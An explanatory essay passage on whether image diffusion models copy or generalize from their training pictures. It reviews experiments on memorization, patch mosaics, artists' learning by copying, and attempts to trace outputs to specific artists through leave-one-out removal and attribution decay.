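If a model assembled its pictures from pieces of particular training pictures, a model trained on different pictures should produce different results. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, drew two sets with no picture in common, trained a network on each, and generated pictures from both, starting from the same noise. They repeated this with sets of 1 to 100,000 faces.

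Trained on up to 100 faces each, the two networks copied their own training pictures, so their results were different. With 1,000, the results still resembled particular training faces but were distorted. With 100,000, the networks generated nearly the same face even though they had learned from different photographs, and that face no longer resembled the closest one in either training set.

The researchers also examined how the networks remove noise. A network breaks a noisy picture into a set of simple patterns, keeps those that stand out from the noise and shrinks the rest. In the ideal version of this method, the fraction of each pattern that remains is

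c² ÷ (c² + σ²)

where c is the strength of the pattern in the clean picture and σ is the strength of the noise. A pattern three times as strong as the noise keeps 90 percent of its strength, and one a third as strong keeps 10 percent. The patterns turned out to be ripples that follow the outlines of objects and fill the smooth areas between them. The networks used such ripples even on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the preference comes partly from the network and not only from the pictures.

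Both sets of faces came from the same collection, though. The experiment shows that the result didn't depend on which faces the researchers drew from it, but the result would still depend on the collection. We would have no reason to expect two networks trained on portraits by different painters to converge.

### How much a picture reveals about the training set

Kadkhodaie's team compared pairs of networks. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, turned the idea into a measurement. Suppose that someone trains many models, each on a different random sample from a large collection, and shows us one picture from one of them. Model information is the amount of information the picture gives us about which model made it:

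model information = I(Φ; X)

Φ is the model, X is the picture, and I is the same measure of shared information that Conklin and colleagues used for language models. If every model copies its own training pictures, a single picture is enough to identify the model that made it, but if all the models produce the same range of pictures, it provides no information about which one made it.

Pai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, with 6.7 million to 83 million weights, on between 10 and 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. For every combination they trained four networks on separate random samples. Model information stayed high while the networks copied, fell gradually over more than a tenfold increase in the number of pictures, and then followed roughly

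model information ≈ F + C ÷ N

N is the number of training pictures, and C and F are constants for a network of a given size. F is the amount that remains even when all the networks have the same training set, because training runs differ and the estimate is slightly biased. Doubling the number of pictures halves the rest, which is the information an output contains about its training set.

The researchers also counted copies directly, by comparing each output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training pictures. Copying stopped at about the point where model information was falling, and larger networks needed more training pictures to reach that point. Just past it, the networks produced new but blurry pictures, which became more realistic as the number of training pictures grew.

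A formula with nine adjustable constants can fit many curves, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit. Pai and colleagues fitted their formula only to the three smaller network sizes, then used it to predict the results of training the largest on 250,000 pictures, more than in any earlier run. Model information came within 7 percent of the prediction, and a standard score for image quality came within 15 percent. As predicted, none of the outputs were copies.

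Model information is an average, so it is of limited use for studying any one artist. A few unusual outputs could reveal a great deal about the training set even if thousands of ordinary ones reveal almost nothing. Every sample also came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test the effect of leaving out a whole category of pictures, which is closer to removing an artist's work from the training set.

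### Learning a rule

A model's new picture may only rearrange parts of its training pictures. To test whether the model has learned more than that, researchers need to know the rule its training pictures follow, and nobody knows this for photographs or paintings. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) therefore uses artificial pictures that follow an exact rule. Each has 36 black or white pixels divided into groups, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels.

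With groups of three, about 16.8 million pictures are valid, and the model trained on 4,096 of them. After about 10,000 training steps, nearly all its pictures obeyed the rule, and most were new. It began to copy training pictures only after several hundred thousand steps. Wang and colleagues call the interval between these points the innovation window. Larger training sets delay copying roughly in proportion to their size, much as earlier work on diffusion models had found, but they hardly change how long the model takes to learn the rule.

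Harder rules take much longer to learn. Each extra pixel per group, from two to four, multiplied the learning time by about ten, and with groups of nine or more the models did not learn the rule within a million steps. They began copying the training pictures instead, and most of the valid pictures they made were copies. With groups of six, the model failed to learn the rule from 2,048 training pictures but learned it from 8,192.

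Wang and colleagues found that the new valid pictures mostly recombined groups that had appeared in training. This does little to support the compressor description, because a model that had learned the rule perfectly would also have produced groups from the training set. A group of six has only 32 valid arrangements and a group of twelve has only 2,048, whereas the training set contained more than 12,000 such groups, so it left out hardly any valid arrangements.

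Their other rules are better evidence. In one, exactly K of the 36 pixels must be white, and the model learned this about as fast as the easiest version of the even-number rule. Combining pieces of several valid pictures would often give the wrong number of white pixels, so the model must have learned to coordinate the whole picture. The model made more mistakes on six-by-six Sudoku grids, but a substantial share of the grids it produced were new and valid. These models used attention, unlike the convolutional networks that drew three-legged trousers.

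### Pieces of pictures or regularities of images?

The patch mosaic seems to support the artists who sued Stability AI and called its program a "complex collage tool". In Kamb and Ganguli's theorem, every pixel comes from a training patch, and anyone with the training set could find that patch. The theorem's predictions closely match the output of trained networks and share their mistakes, which suggests that small convolutional models behave much like this.

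On the other reading, the patches are too small and common to belong to anyone. A five-pixel square of blue sky could come from thousands of photographs, and a model that reproduces it has learned what skies look like. The patches are much larger in the early stages, when the model sets the layout, and larger patches are more likely to be distinctive. So the claim that a model takes something from a particular picture is more plausible for composition than for fine texture.

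The formula also works differently from a network, because it searches every patch in the training set at every step, while a finished network has only its weights. The two can still give the same answers by different methods. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, found signs of this difference in models that choose each pixel from a small set of colors. With eight colors and windows of three by three pixels, the network and the patch formula agreed on the most likely color 92 percent of the time. They agreed only 82 percent of the time with windows of seven by seven, where few of the possible patches appear in any training set. In a related kind of model, an exact lookup gives no answer when no training patch matches, but the trained networks still gave one, evidently by some means other than exact matching.

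Hunt and colleagues applied the local formula itself to two training sets with no pictures in common. Given the same noise, it produced nearly identical mosaics from the two sets, and both resembled the networks' outputs. The program certainly assembled these mosaics from patches of particular training pictures, but it made almost no difference which pictures they were. A patch mosaic can therefore be built as a collage without depending on any one work.

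For ordinary subjects and large training sets, then, the evidence suggests that models learn regularities of images in general. An artist's style could be an exception. If only one illustrator uses a certain texture, every patch with that texture comes from her work or from imitations of it, however large the training set is, so the model would have learned a regularity of her pictures.

### From small models to large ones

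None of these experiments used a system like Stable Diffusion. Most of the pictures were between 28 and 64 pixels wide, and the models did not respond to written prompts. Such prompts may encourage copying by narrowing the range of relevant pictures.

Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed grid in which each position represents 8 by 8 pixels. A window five positions wide would cover 40 by 40 pixels of the finished picture, large enough to contain an eye or a signature. Nobody knows whether the patch theory holds on such a grid, but if it does, the pieces would be more distinctive than those in the experiments.

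Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that large models rarely copy because developers stop training them long before copying would begin. They think researchers have largely explained this, and that the more important question, still open, is what a model learns before training stops. They trained models on up to 16,384 small pictures and caution that the results may not all carry over to larger systems.

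They also found that the usual measures of quality don't help answer it. These measures compare a model's pictures as a group with real pictures. In their experiments, the scores against the training set and against unseen pictures stayed almost the same even as the model went from making new pictures to copying training pictures. For models that take prompts, they suggest testing how well a model handles prompts it has never seen. Pai and colleagues say they would need a better way to estimate model information before applying it to existing large models.

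Fine-tuning differs even more from these experiments. Ogbogu Kalu fine-tuned a model on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert. Kadkhodaie's networks copied their training images when trained on sets that small, but they started untrained, while Kalu's model had already trained on billions of pictures. It could use general regularities for the princess and the forest, but it had very few pictures from which to learn what made them look like Mengert's.

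## How does a model's learning compare with an artist's?

When AI companies compare training to human learning, they usually use the example of someone reading a book. Artists also learn by copying. The Impressionists imitated Japanese prints, and van Gogh and Picasso copied old masters long after they could paint for themselves. Teachers disagree about whether copying helps. Viktor Lowenfeld, an influential writer on art education, argued in the 1950s that artistic expression should be as free of copying as possible.

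### Learning by copying

In *How Copying Artwork Affects Students' Artistic Creativity*, Ishibashi and Okada ran an experiment with 30 undergraduates who had not trained in drawing since at least middle school. On the first day, each student made two original ballpoint pen drawings of simple objects, such as a cocktail glass. On the second day, 20 students copied two abstract drawings by a modern Japanese artist while trying to imagine his intentions, and the other ten continued making original drawings. On the third day, ten of the copiers had to draw in the artist's style, while the other 20 students made another original drawing.

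Two professional artists scored the students' original drawings from the first and third days on 17 aspects of creativity, without knowing which group each student was in. The scores of the students who had copied rose significantly more than those of the students who had not. The copiers' new drawings were also less similar to the artist's work than those of students who had to use his style, averaging 3.3 on a seven-point similarity scale compared with 5.9 (Okada, 2016, *The role of inspiration in artistic creation*).

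Ishibashi and Okada think copying weakened the students' belief that a drawing should be realistic. The share of copiers who drew realistically fell from 70 percent before copying to 20 percent afterward. Among students who had not copied, it rose from 80 to 90 percent, and half said they had failed to think of anything new and just sketched what they saw. The copiers talked aloud as they worked. One said of the artist, "He doesn't draw outlines, does he?" Another compared the artist's picture with the previous day's drawings and said that "mine were not so original".

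Each group had only ten students, so the result needs support from other experiments. Modern artists may also simply prefer drawings that look less like school sketches. In one of two further experiments Okada describes, copying unfamiliar styles made students' drawings more creative, but copying realistic drawings did not. In the other, looking at an unfamiliar drawing for long enough worked as well as copying it, while a verbal suggestion had no effect. The benefit seems to come from close attention to work that doesn't fit the student's idea of a drawing.

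Fine-tuning on two abstract drawings would teach a model to make pictures like those two, whereas the students felt free to draw differently from both the artist's work and their own earlier work. Picasso described a similar process when he imagined copying Velázquez's *Las Meninas* (*The Maids of Honor*). He would try moving a figure a little, then have to change the light to suit its new position, and eventually he would have "my Maids of Honor".

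Developing one's own style takes much longer than three days. Okada and a colleague interviewed contemporary Japanese artists, including nine who had worked for an average of 20 years, and went through their portfolios with them. In their early twenties, the artists tended to follow what their teachers had taught them or tried to be original by being different from others. One recalled that his work at that age looked like someone else's. In their late twenties, they began to give up earlier ways of working. A woman who had used iron as a student found knitting much more natural, and a man decided that his time as a sculptor was over. By their late thirties, some felt that all their work came from a single source. These are successful artists' memories of their own careers, so they may make their development seem more orderly than it was.

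Okada also followed one artist, Takeshi Shinohara, for about nine months after Shinohara saw a replica of Marcel Duchamp's *Large Glass* in a Tokyo museum. Shinohara, who had more than 30 years' experience, made over 100 drawings and photographs in the first few weeks. After about two months he arrived at a concept he called "white noise", and he spent the following months on works that differ from Duchamp's. Okada suspects that earlier in his career Shinohara might only have altered parts of the *Large Glass*.

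### People copy without knowing it

Examples can also narrow what people make. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked 94 students to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. About half of them first looked for 90 seconds at three example creatures, all of which had four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, 37 percent of these students' creatures had tails and 17 percent had antennae, compared with 15 and 5 percent in the other group. In later experiments, a 23-minute task between seeing the examples and drawing did not significantly weaken the effect, and neither did telling students to make their ideas very different from the examples. People may borrow from examples after a brief look at familiar kinds of features, but copying something strange for much longer can lead them to make something different.

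People also mistake other people's ideas for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four students take turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own answers, and afterward to think of new ones that nobody had given. According to Ronald Kellogg's account, reprinted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75 percent of the students claimed at least one answer that wasn't theirs, and 70 percent offered at least one old answer as new. But only 3 to 9 percent of the answers were mistakes, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The rate depends on the task, and *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), in which people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, reports substantially more plagiarism.

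People are more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after reworking it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students suggest new uses for everyday objects such as a brick, then write down improvements to some of their group's ideas. A week later, the students tried to recall their own ideas. On average, they wrongly claimed about 1.4 of the other people's ideas they had improved for their own use, compared with 0.3 of those they had left alone. Imagining an idea in use made no significant difference. In earlier work, offering people money to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect. Artists constantly rework what they see, so they may be most likely to forget the source of an idea when they have changed it a great deal.

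The best-known legal case of unconscious copying involves George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) ruled that Harrison had infringed copyright by copying "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, even though he hadn't realized he was doing so. Both songs use one short phrase four times and then repeat a second phrase, with the same harmonies and the same ornamental note in the same place. The two phrases were common property, but even Harrison's own expert had never seen them combined that way. Harrison couldn't remember how the melody had taken shape, and the musician Billy Preston, who recorded the song first, may have contributed part of it. The judge concluded that Harrison liked the combination because his subconscious "knew it already had worked" in a song he had forgotten.

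The judge inferred what had happened in Harrison's mind from how similar the songs were and how well known the earlier one was. "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and a top hit in England for seven. Repetition also makes models more likely to memorize a work, but a model can retain much more detail. Harrison kept a short melody and its harmony, while the language model Llama 3.1 70B could write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. People can learn a whole book by heart, but it normally takes effort, whereas the model memorized this one as a by-product of training.

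People also fill gaps in memory with plausible inventions, as the writer Ted Chiang argued chatbots do when they give false answers. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to retell a Native American story. They left out details that puzzled them and made others more familiar, for example by turning canoes into boats. So both models and people store some things nearly exactly, keep the gist of others and invent the rest.

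### How much art does a model need to see?

The most obvious difference is the number of examples. Someone who looked at 100 pictures a day for 50 years would see about 1.8 million, less than a thousandth of the 2.3 billion in Stable Diffusion's first round of training. But an artist also sees the world all day, and learns from it what hands, weather and distance look like. Stable Diffusion learned similar things from most of its pictures.

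Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tried to separate experience of art from other visual experience. They trained an image generator on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out pictures whose captions or contents suggested art. They used a text encoder trained only on text instead of CLIP, the network that reads prompts for early versions of Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's training had included pictures of art. One of the researchers checked 10,000 of the remaining photographs by hand and found no paintings, but 71 contained other art or design, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 65,000 such pictures, so the model's training still included a little art.

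As a check, the team searched for a string of numbers that could stand in for a word in the prompt and make the model paint like van Gogh, without changing the model. This worked with Stable Diffusion but not with the model trained on photographs. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the model for each of 17 painters, using between 9 and 50 paintings, 22 on average. With the add-ons, the model could draw new scenes in each painter's style.

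The team showed 42 online workers three real paintings by an artist and asked which of two other pictures better matched the style. The workers preferred the new model's picture to one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2 percent of the time. When Stable Diffusion also had an add-on, the two models did about equally well. The new model won only 31.5 percent of comparisons with StyleAligned, a method that makes Stable Diffusion follow the look of a reference picture without further training. StyleAligned's style score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when applied to the model trained on photographs. Training on a lot of art therefore seems to help a model pick up a style from a reference picture without further training, as seeing a lot of art presumably helps an experienced painter.

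Ren and colleagues also trained an add-on on 11 works by the artist Alan Kenny, with his permission. He said people who know him would mistake some of the results for his own pictures, and he recognized his way of grading colors across a landscape. He found the compositions weak but saw some originality in the pictures. Similarly, Hollie Mengert did not see her own decisions in the pictures from Ogbogu Kalu's model.

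The experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can only paint by mixing stored art, because this model had almost no art to store. It learned about the world from photographs and learned each style from a couple of dozen paintings. The team's estimates of which training pictures most influenced an image are approximate, but they suggest the model drew on both sources. For an image in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings, while for images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein they were photographs. The add-on for each style could still have stored pieces of its paintings, so the study mainly supports the view that the model learned everything other than the style itself, rather than storing it. Ren and colleagues add that photographers make aesthetic choices too, so even a model that had seen no paintings would have learned something about composition and light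 from people.

### Hands, intentions and second thoughts

Painters also learn with their bodies. The philosopher Richard Wollheim counted motor habits as part of a painter's style, and a slanting stroke may come from the way an arm swings. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns only the marks that strokes leave, and it changes the whole picture at every step instead of making strokes.

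For *Creative Cognitive Process of Art Making*, Yokochi and Okada watched a Chinese ink painter draw in a temple, then asked him to make 16 pictures, eight of them starting from random lines drawn by the audience. He seemed to form his idea of the whole picture gradually, as he drew one part after another. A diffusion model usually sets the broad layout first and adds the details later. In those eight pictures, the painter worked from lines he hadn't chosen, much as a diffusion model works from random noise. But he could decide halfway through what the picture would be, while a model follows a prompt that someone else wrote.

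The objection that models lack intentions depends on what "intention" means. If it means a complete plan that exists before the first mark, the ink painter didn't have one either. If it means a purpose that the artist can form and revise, the user of an image generator mostly supplies it. Kalu chose the 32 pictures, wrote prompts and decided that the results were good enough to publish.

He also supplied the criticism. The artists in Okada's interviews abandoned whole bodies of work because they were dissatisfied with them. A diffusion model has no step for judging a finished picture and deciding to stop painting that way. Developers can add another model that scores the pictures and triggers revisions, but its standards usually come from people's ratings. Improving a picture by a fixed standard is also different from deciding that the standard was wrong, as the woman who took up knitting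 did.

### Inventing a style

Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, tried to get new painting styles from programs that had seen no art at all. They took all the training photographs themselves. In their main method, a network looks at a photograph and chooses brushstrokes, and a simulated brush paints them on a blank canvas. A second network then has to rebuild the photograph from the painting. Training reduces the error

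total error = d(rebuilt photograph, photograph) + β × d(painting, photograph)

where d measures how different two pictures are, and β sets how realistic the painting itself must be. The program can't copy the photograph dot by dot, because the researchers limit how much information it can use to describe its strokes. It has to find strokes that suggest the subject well enough for the second network to recognize it. Without the realism term, the program swapped light and dark about half the time, since the second network could rebuild a photograph just as well from a negative.

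The painting is in effect a lossy compressed version of the photograph, and its style comes from what the program has to leave out because it paints with a brush. This compression produces a style without any stored art. In a second method, the user picks another photograph as inspiration, and the program transfers that photograph's textures to the subject before painting it.

Abrahamsen and Yao call the results objective proof that their model doesn't plagiarize human styles. They are right about the training data, and this refutes the claim that a program can only blend art that people have made. But people designed the brush and set the limits, and the researchers chose the photographs used as inspiration. They did not ask viewers whether the paintings share a recognizable style or a new one, and they do not claim to match an artist's sense of beauty.

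A new style may need more than a new look. *Style-Aware Generative Models*, an essay on how programs might invent styles, argues that image generators can already produce a picture in practically any style, but that a style also has a place in history, with rivals and followers. By this account, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 produced one recognizable style, the glossy fake imagery typified by "Shrimp Jesus", but only by accident. Training on people's preferences had narrowed its output, and viewers gave the result a name. DALL·E 3 could not then invent "a response to Shrimp Jesus after that soon got boring". The essay proposes training a model on the dates of artworks, so that it learns which works could have influenced which, and then simulating artists and critics who react to one another.

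Most artists also fail by this standard, since few start a movement. An artist needs other people to take up a style, so a program might fail because nobody follows it rather than because of how it learned. Personal style is the fairer comparison. Okada's artists developed theirs by trying to get away from what they had learned. A model could do something similar if a developer rewarded it for being different, but it would also need a way to distinguish interesting departures from merely odd ones. Abrahamsen and Yao's reconstruction test is a simple attempt at this, because it rejects paintings from which the subject can't be recovered.

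### Writers and models imitate the same authors

The most direct comparison between people and models has been in prose writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and detailed instructions about content. Writers had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three language models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

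The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. The copy learned to turn these descriptions back into the author's words. The researchers kept the passages that the human writers had to emulate out of the training data, so a model could not reproduce them from memory.

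Readers compared a human passage with one from a model, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates were the general readers. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage. The study reports the figures for fine-tuned models, and the earlier ones are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Model given instructions only | Fine-tuned model |
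|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| College graduates | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning changed the experts' minds completely and removed most of the signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97 percent of the passages written from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the experts disliked the passages that the detector rated most machine-like, partly because these were full of clichés. After fine-tuning, that link with clichés nearly disappeared. The models did not simply repeat the authors' wording, as their passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

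The first round suggests that people learn more from a few examples. When both had the same 20 excerpts, experts judged the trained writers' work much better than the models', even though the models had probably already trained on books by such famous authors. In the second round, the fine-tuned models had an advantage because they learned from the authors' complete works and the writers did not. Someone who had spent years absorbing one novelist might have beaten the models. But the models did about as well with authors who had written little as with those who had written a lot, so they may not have needed the complete works.

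A 450-word passage also can't show whether a writer can develop a character over 300 pages, though it does show voice and rhythm. Every passage in the study was an imitation with prescribed content. The fine-tuned models were better at sounding like an existing author, an ability that both descriptions of generative models would lead us to expect.

### Does the process matter if the result is alike?

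Objections to comparing models with artists often start from what art is. Harry Jiang, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023) that image generators are not artists, because art is a human activity rooted in experience and culture. They also argued that calling a program "inspired" hides the people whose work it uses. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of artists, cites their paper in noting that people still disagree about whether a program's output can be art. But even if only people can make art, a model could still learn a style, so the argument is stronger against calling a model an artist than against saying that it learns.

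The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik made a different objection in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They regard language and image models as a cultural technology like writing or libraries, which passes on what people already know, whereas children find things out by acting on the world. One of their tasks was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with drawing, but the teapot works better. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did less well. Those models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The distinction is still useful for art, since imitating Mengert requires only learning what people already know.

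"Humans read; AI systems copy," write Chakrabarty and colleagues. They object that a developer has to reproduce works exactly to train on them, while human memory does not store works verbatim. Learning does begin differently, but that difference is a weaker guide to what remains afterward, because a trained model keeps most works only as faint contributions to general patterns, and Harrison remembered a tune well enough to infringe its copyright.

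These differences don't matter to someone choosing between two anonymous passages, but they matter for predicting what a learner will do next. In ten years Mengert may be drawing quite differently, as Okada's artists were, for reasons that were not visible in her earlier pictures. Kalu's model will keep producing the look of the same 32 illustrations until someone trains it again. Scale also matters, even if the learning is exactly the same. An illustrator who learned to imitate Mengert could produce a few pictures a week, but anyone could download Kalu's model and make hundreds in a day.

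Like models, people compress what they experience. In the essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Princeton researcher Henry Conklin points out that he can't recall every conversation or dinner of his life. He remembers a few moments precisely and keeps only a general impression of the rest, such as the warmth he feels toward his college friends. He argues that this loss makes learning possible, because a system that discards incidental detail treats similar things alike, which an exact record of everything would not do.

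Conklin illustrates the point with his own memories, which don't show that brains and models compress in the same way. But psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for decades. Some think people judge a new thing by comparing it with particular examples they remember, and others think people store an average of the examples. In a 1968 experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of a few dot patterns. Afterward, people sorted the undistorted originals well even though they had never seen them. A stored average would explain this, but theorists later showed that comparing each pattern with many remembered examples can produce the same result. If psychologists can't easily tell the two explanations apart in people, a model's good imitation of a painter won't show whether it stored particular paintings or an average of them.

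Artists and models differ more clearly in who decides what to forget. Conklin writes that he defines himself partly by deciding what is relevant in each moment and forgetting the rest. A model's developer makes that decision for it by choosing what training rewards, and the model cannot later conclude that it kept the wrong things.

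## Can an output be traced to the artists whose work was used?

The judge in George Harrison's case could not test what Harrison would have written had he never heard "He's So Fine". Such a test is possible in principle for a generative model. In leave-one-out removal, a researcher retrains the model without a particular work and gives it the same prompt and starting noise.

Removing a work from the training data tests whether a picture depends on it, while comparing the two tests only whether they look alike. A model might draw a sunset that closely resembles one of its training photographs, yet it would have drawn the same sunset without that photograph because it learned from thousands of others. It might also depend on a single museum photograph to draw a knight in armor, even though the finished scene looks nothing like that photograph.

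Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, compared the two tests on models trained on only 384 tiny pictures. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training pictures it most resembled and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one picture in 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. So resemblance is some evidence of dependence, but for most generated pictures, none of the eight most similar training pictures was among the eight that mattered most. The comparison took 385 models, one trained on the full set and one without each picture.

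### Switching off an artist

Retraining a model for every removal takes far too much computation when the collection is large. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, published in Nature Communications, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided retraining by building each model from a group of smaller diffusion models, which they call a diffusion ensemble. Each component trains on a different selection of the works. At every step of generating an image, each component predicts the noise, and the program uses the average. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off every component that trained on any of that artist's work, and the remaining components can still generate images.

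Removing one artist must not remove any other. Suppose an ensemble has four components and each artist's work goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the ensemble can handle six artists, each with a different pair. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the artist who has that pair, but every other artist still has at least one component running. With 22 components, the number in most of the 2024 ensembles, and 11 for each artist, there are 705,432 possible combinations.

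The remaining components never trained on the removed artist's work, so they carry none of her influence. However, they are not quite the model that retraining without her would give, because they form a smaller ensemble, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford made every version that a single removal could produce from the same noise. They then measured how far the most different version was from the original, a distance they call the counterfactual radius:

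radius = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

Here y is the original picture, yᵢ is the version made without unit i, and d measures how different two pictures are. A unit can be one image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. If the radius is small, removing even the most influential unit barely changes the picture, so no single unit was needed to make it.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections and measured 25 to 100 pictures from each. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

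average radius ≈ A × N⁻ᵏ

N is the number of training images, and A and k are positive constants. Under this law, every tenfold increase in N shrinks the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this shrinking of the radius attribution decay. The fitted law accounted for 85 percent of the variation between ensembles when d was based on pixels, and 59 percent when d was based on content.

Two of their examples involve artists. A model trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose closest match in the training set was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers switched off everything by Campin, the same noise gave a clearly different picture. A model trained on 50,000 artworks made a picture whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Switching off Jones's work hardly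 changed the picture.

There is less evidence on artists than on single images. Only two of the 24 ensembles treated an artist as the unit, and their collections differ in content as well as size. The smaller, MetFaces, contains faces from works in the Metropolitan Museum, while the larger, ArtBench, covers many kinds of painting. Clearer evidence that size matters comes from digits, clothing and photographs, where the researchers could draw larger and smaller sets from the same collection.

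They also checked whether the ensembles themselves had caused the decline. They took one set of 256 handwritten digits and another of 1,024, and for each set they trained one model on all the digits and one model without each digit in turn, 1,282 models in all. Removing a digit again changed the generated pictures less for the larger set, although this confirms the trend only for tiny images and single removals.

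Another possible explanation is that one image is a smaller share of a larger set. To test this, the researchers divided a collection of digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the removed share stayed at about one percent. The radius still shrank as the collection grew from 256 to 8,192 images. But they formed the groups at random, whereas an artist's portfolio has features that the rest of the collection may lack, so removing it could matter more than removing a random one percent.

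When the researchers restricted the digits to pure black and white, so that pictures could match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 stayed the same whichever unit they removed. In most cases, then, each removal has some effect, but too little to identify a source.

The pictures from the smallest models depended heavily on a few works, as the compressor description predicts, while those from the largest models fit the learner description better. The largest models' pictures could still be collages of common pieces, since the patch mosaics Hunt and colleagues built did not depend on any one source either.

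### Why the nearest match is often wrong

People who want to trace a generated picture usually look for the training image that most resembles it. Dai and Gifford estimated how often this gives the wrong answer. Suppose a picture's closest match is a certain painting. If the model makes a new version without having trained on that painting, and the new version is still closest to it, the painting cannot have caused the likeness. Some matches also change for reasons unrelated to the removal, so the researchers corrected for this:

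false attribution rate = p₁ ÷ p₂

p₁ is the share of pictures that keep their closest match after the researchers remove that match from training, and p₂ is the share that keep it after they remove something else at random. If p₁ were 60 percent and p₂ were 80 percent, about 75 percent of the matches would be wrong.

The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles trained on digits and clothing. Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing and visual technology for more than 20 years, writes on Kaptur that with tens of thousands of training images, the nearest match to an output is almost never its cause.

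A larger training set is more likely to contain an image that happens to look like a given output, and the model depends less on that particular image. When Kadkhodaie's two networks, trained on separate sets of photographs, generated nearly the same face, each did so without the photograph in the other's training set that most resembled the face.

Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because training sets are redundant. The features that matter to a model occur in many pictures, so the rest can make up for a missing one. If they are right, removing duplicates from a training set, which reduces copying, might make outputs easier to trace. They have not tested this.

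When Dai and Gifford call a match wrong, they mean only that the model would have made much the same picture without the matched painting. That painting may still be one of hundreds that together taught the model how to make the picture. Their results do not weaken a near-copy as evidence, because coincidence cannot plausibly explain an almost exact match. They accept that large models sometimes produce near-copies and put the rate at around one in a million, which is the reading of the Stable Diffusion experiments that Carlini rejects.

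Leave-one-out removal could even miss a near-copy. Carlini's team recovered heavily duplicated pictures, and deleting one copy of such a picture from the training data would probably have changed nothing, although anyone could see what the model had copied.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a press release about the study, the law professor James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would show whether a likeness comes from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about. According to the release, nobody yet knows whether attribution decays the same way in large language models.

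### What removing one artist can miss

Melcher objects that the experiment deletes a file but doesn't remove the work from the training data. Any large collection also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous painting. If a model draws a recognizable *Mona Lisa*, he argues, the information must have come from the training data, whichever file the researchers deleted.

In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai what would happen if a developer removed all of David Hockney's paintings from a training set but left in parodies of *A Bigger Splash* and photographs that happen to show it. Dai called such cases speculative but said that a model could still generate something resembling the painting from those traces. By the removal test, the result would not depend on Hockney's own files.

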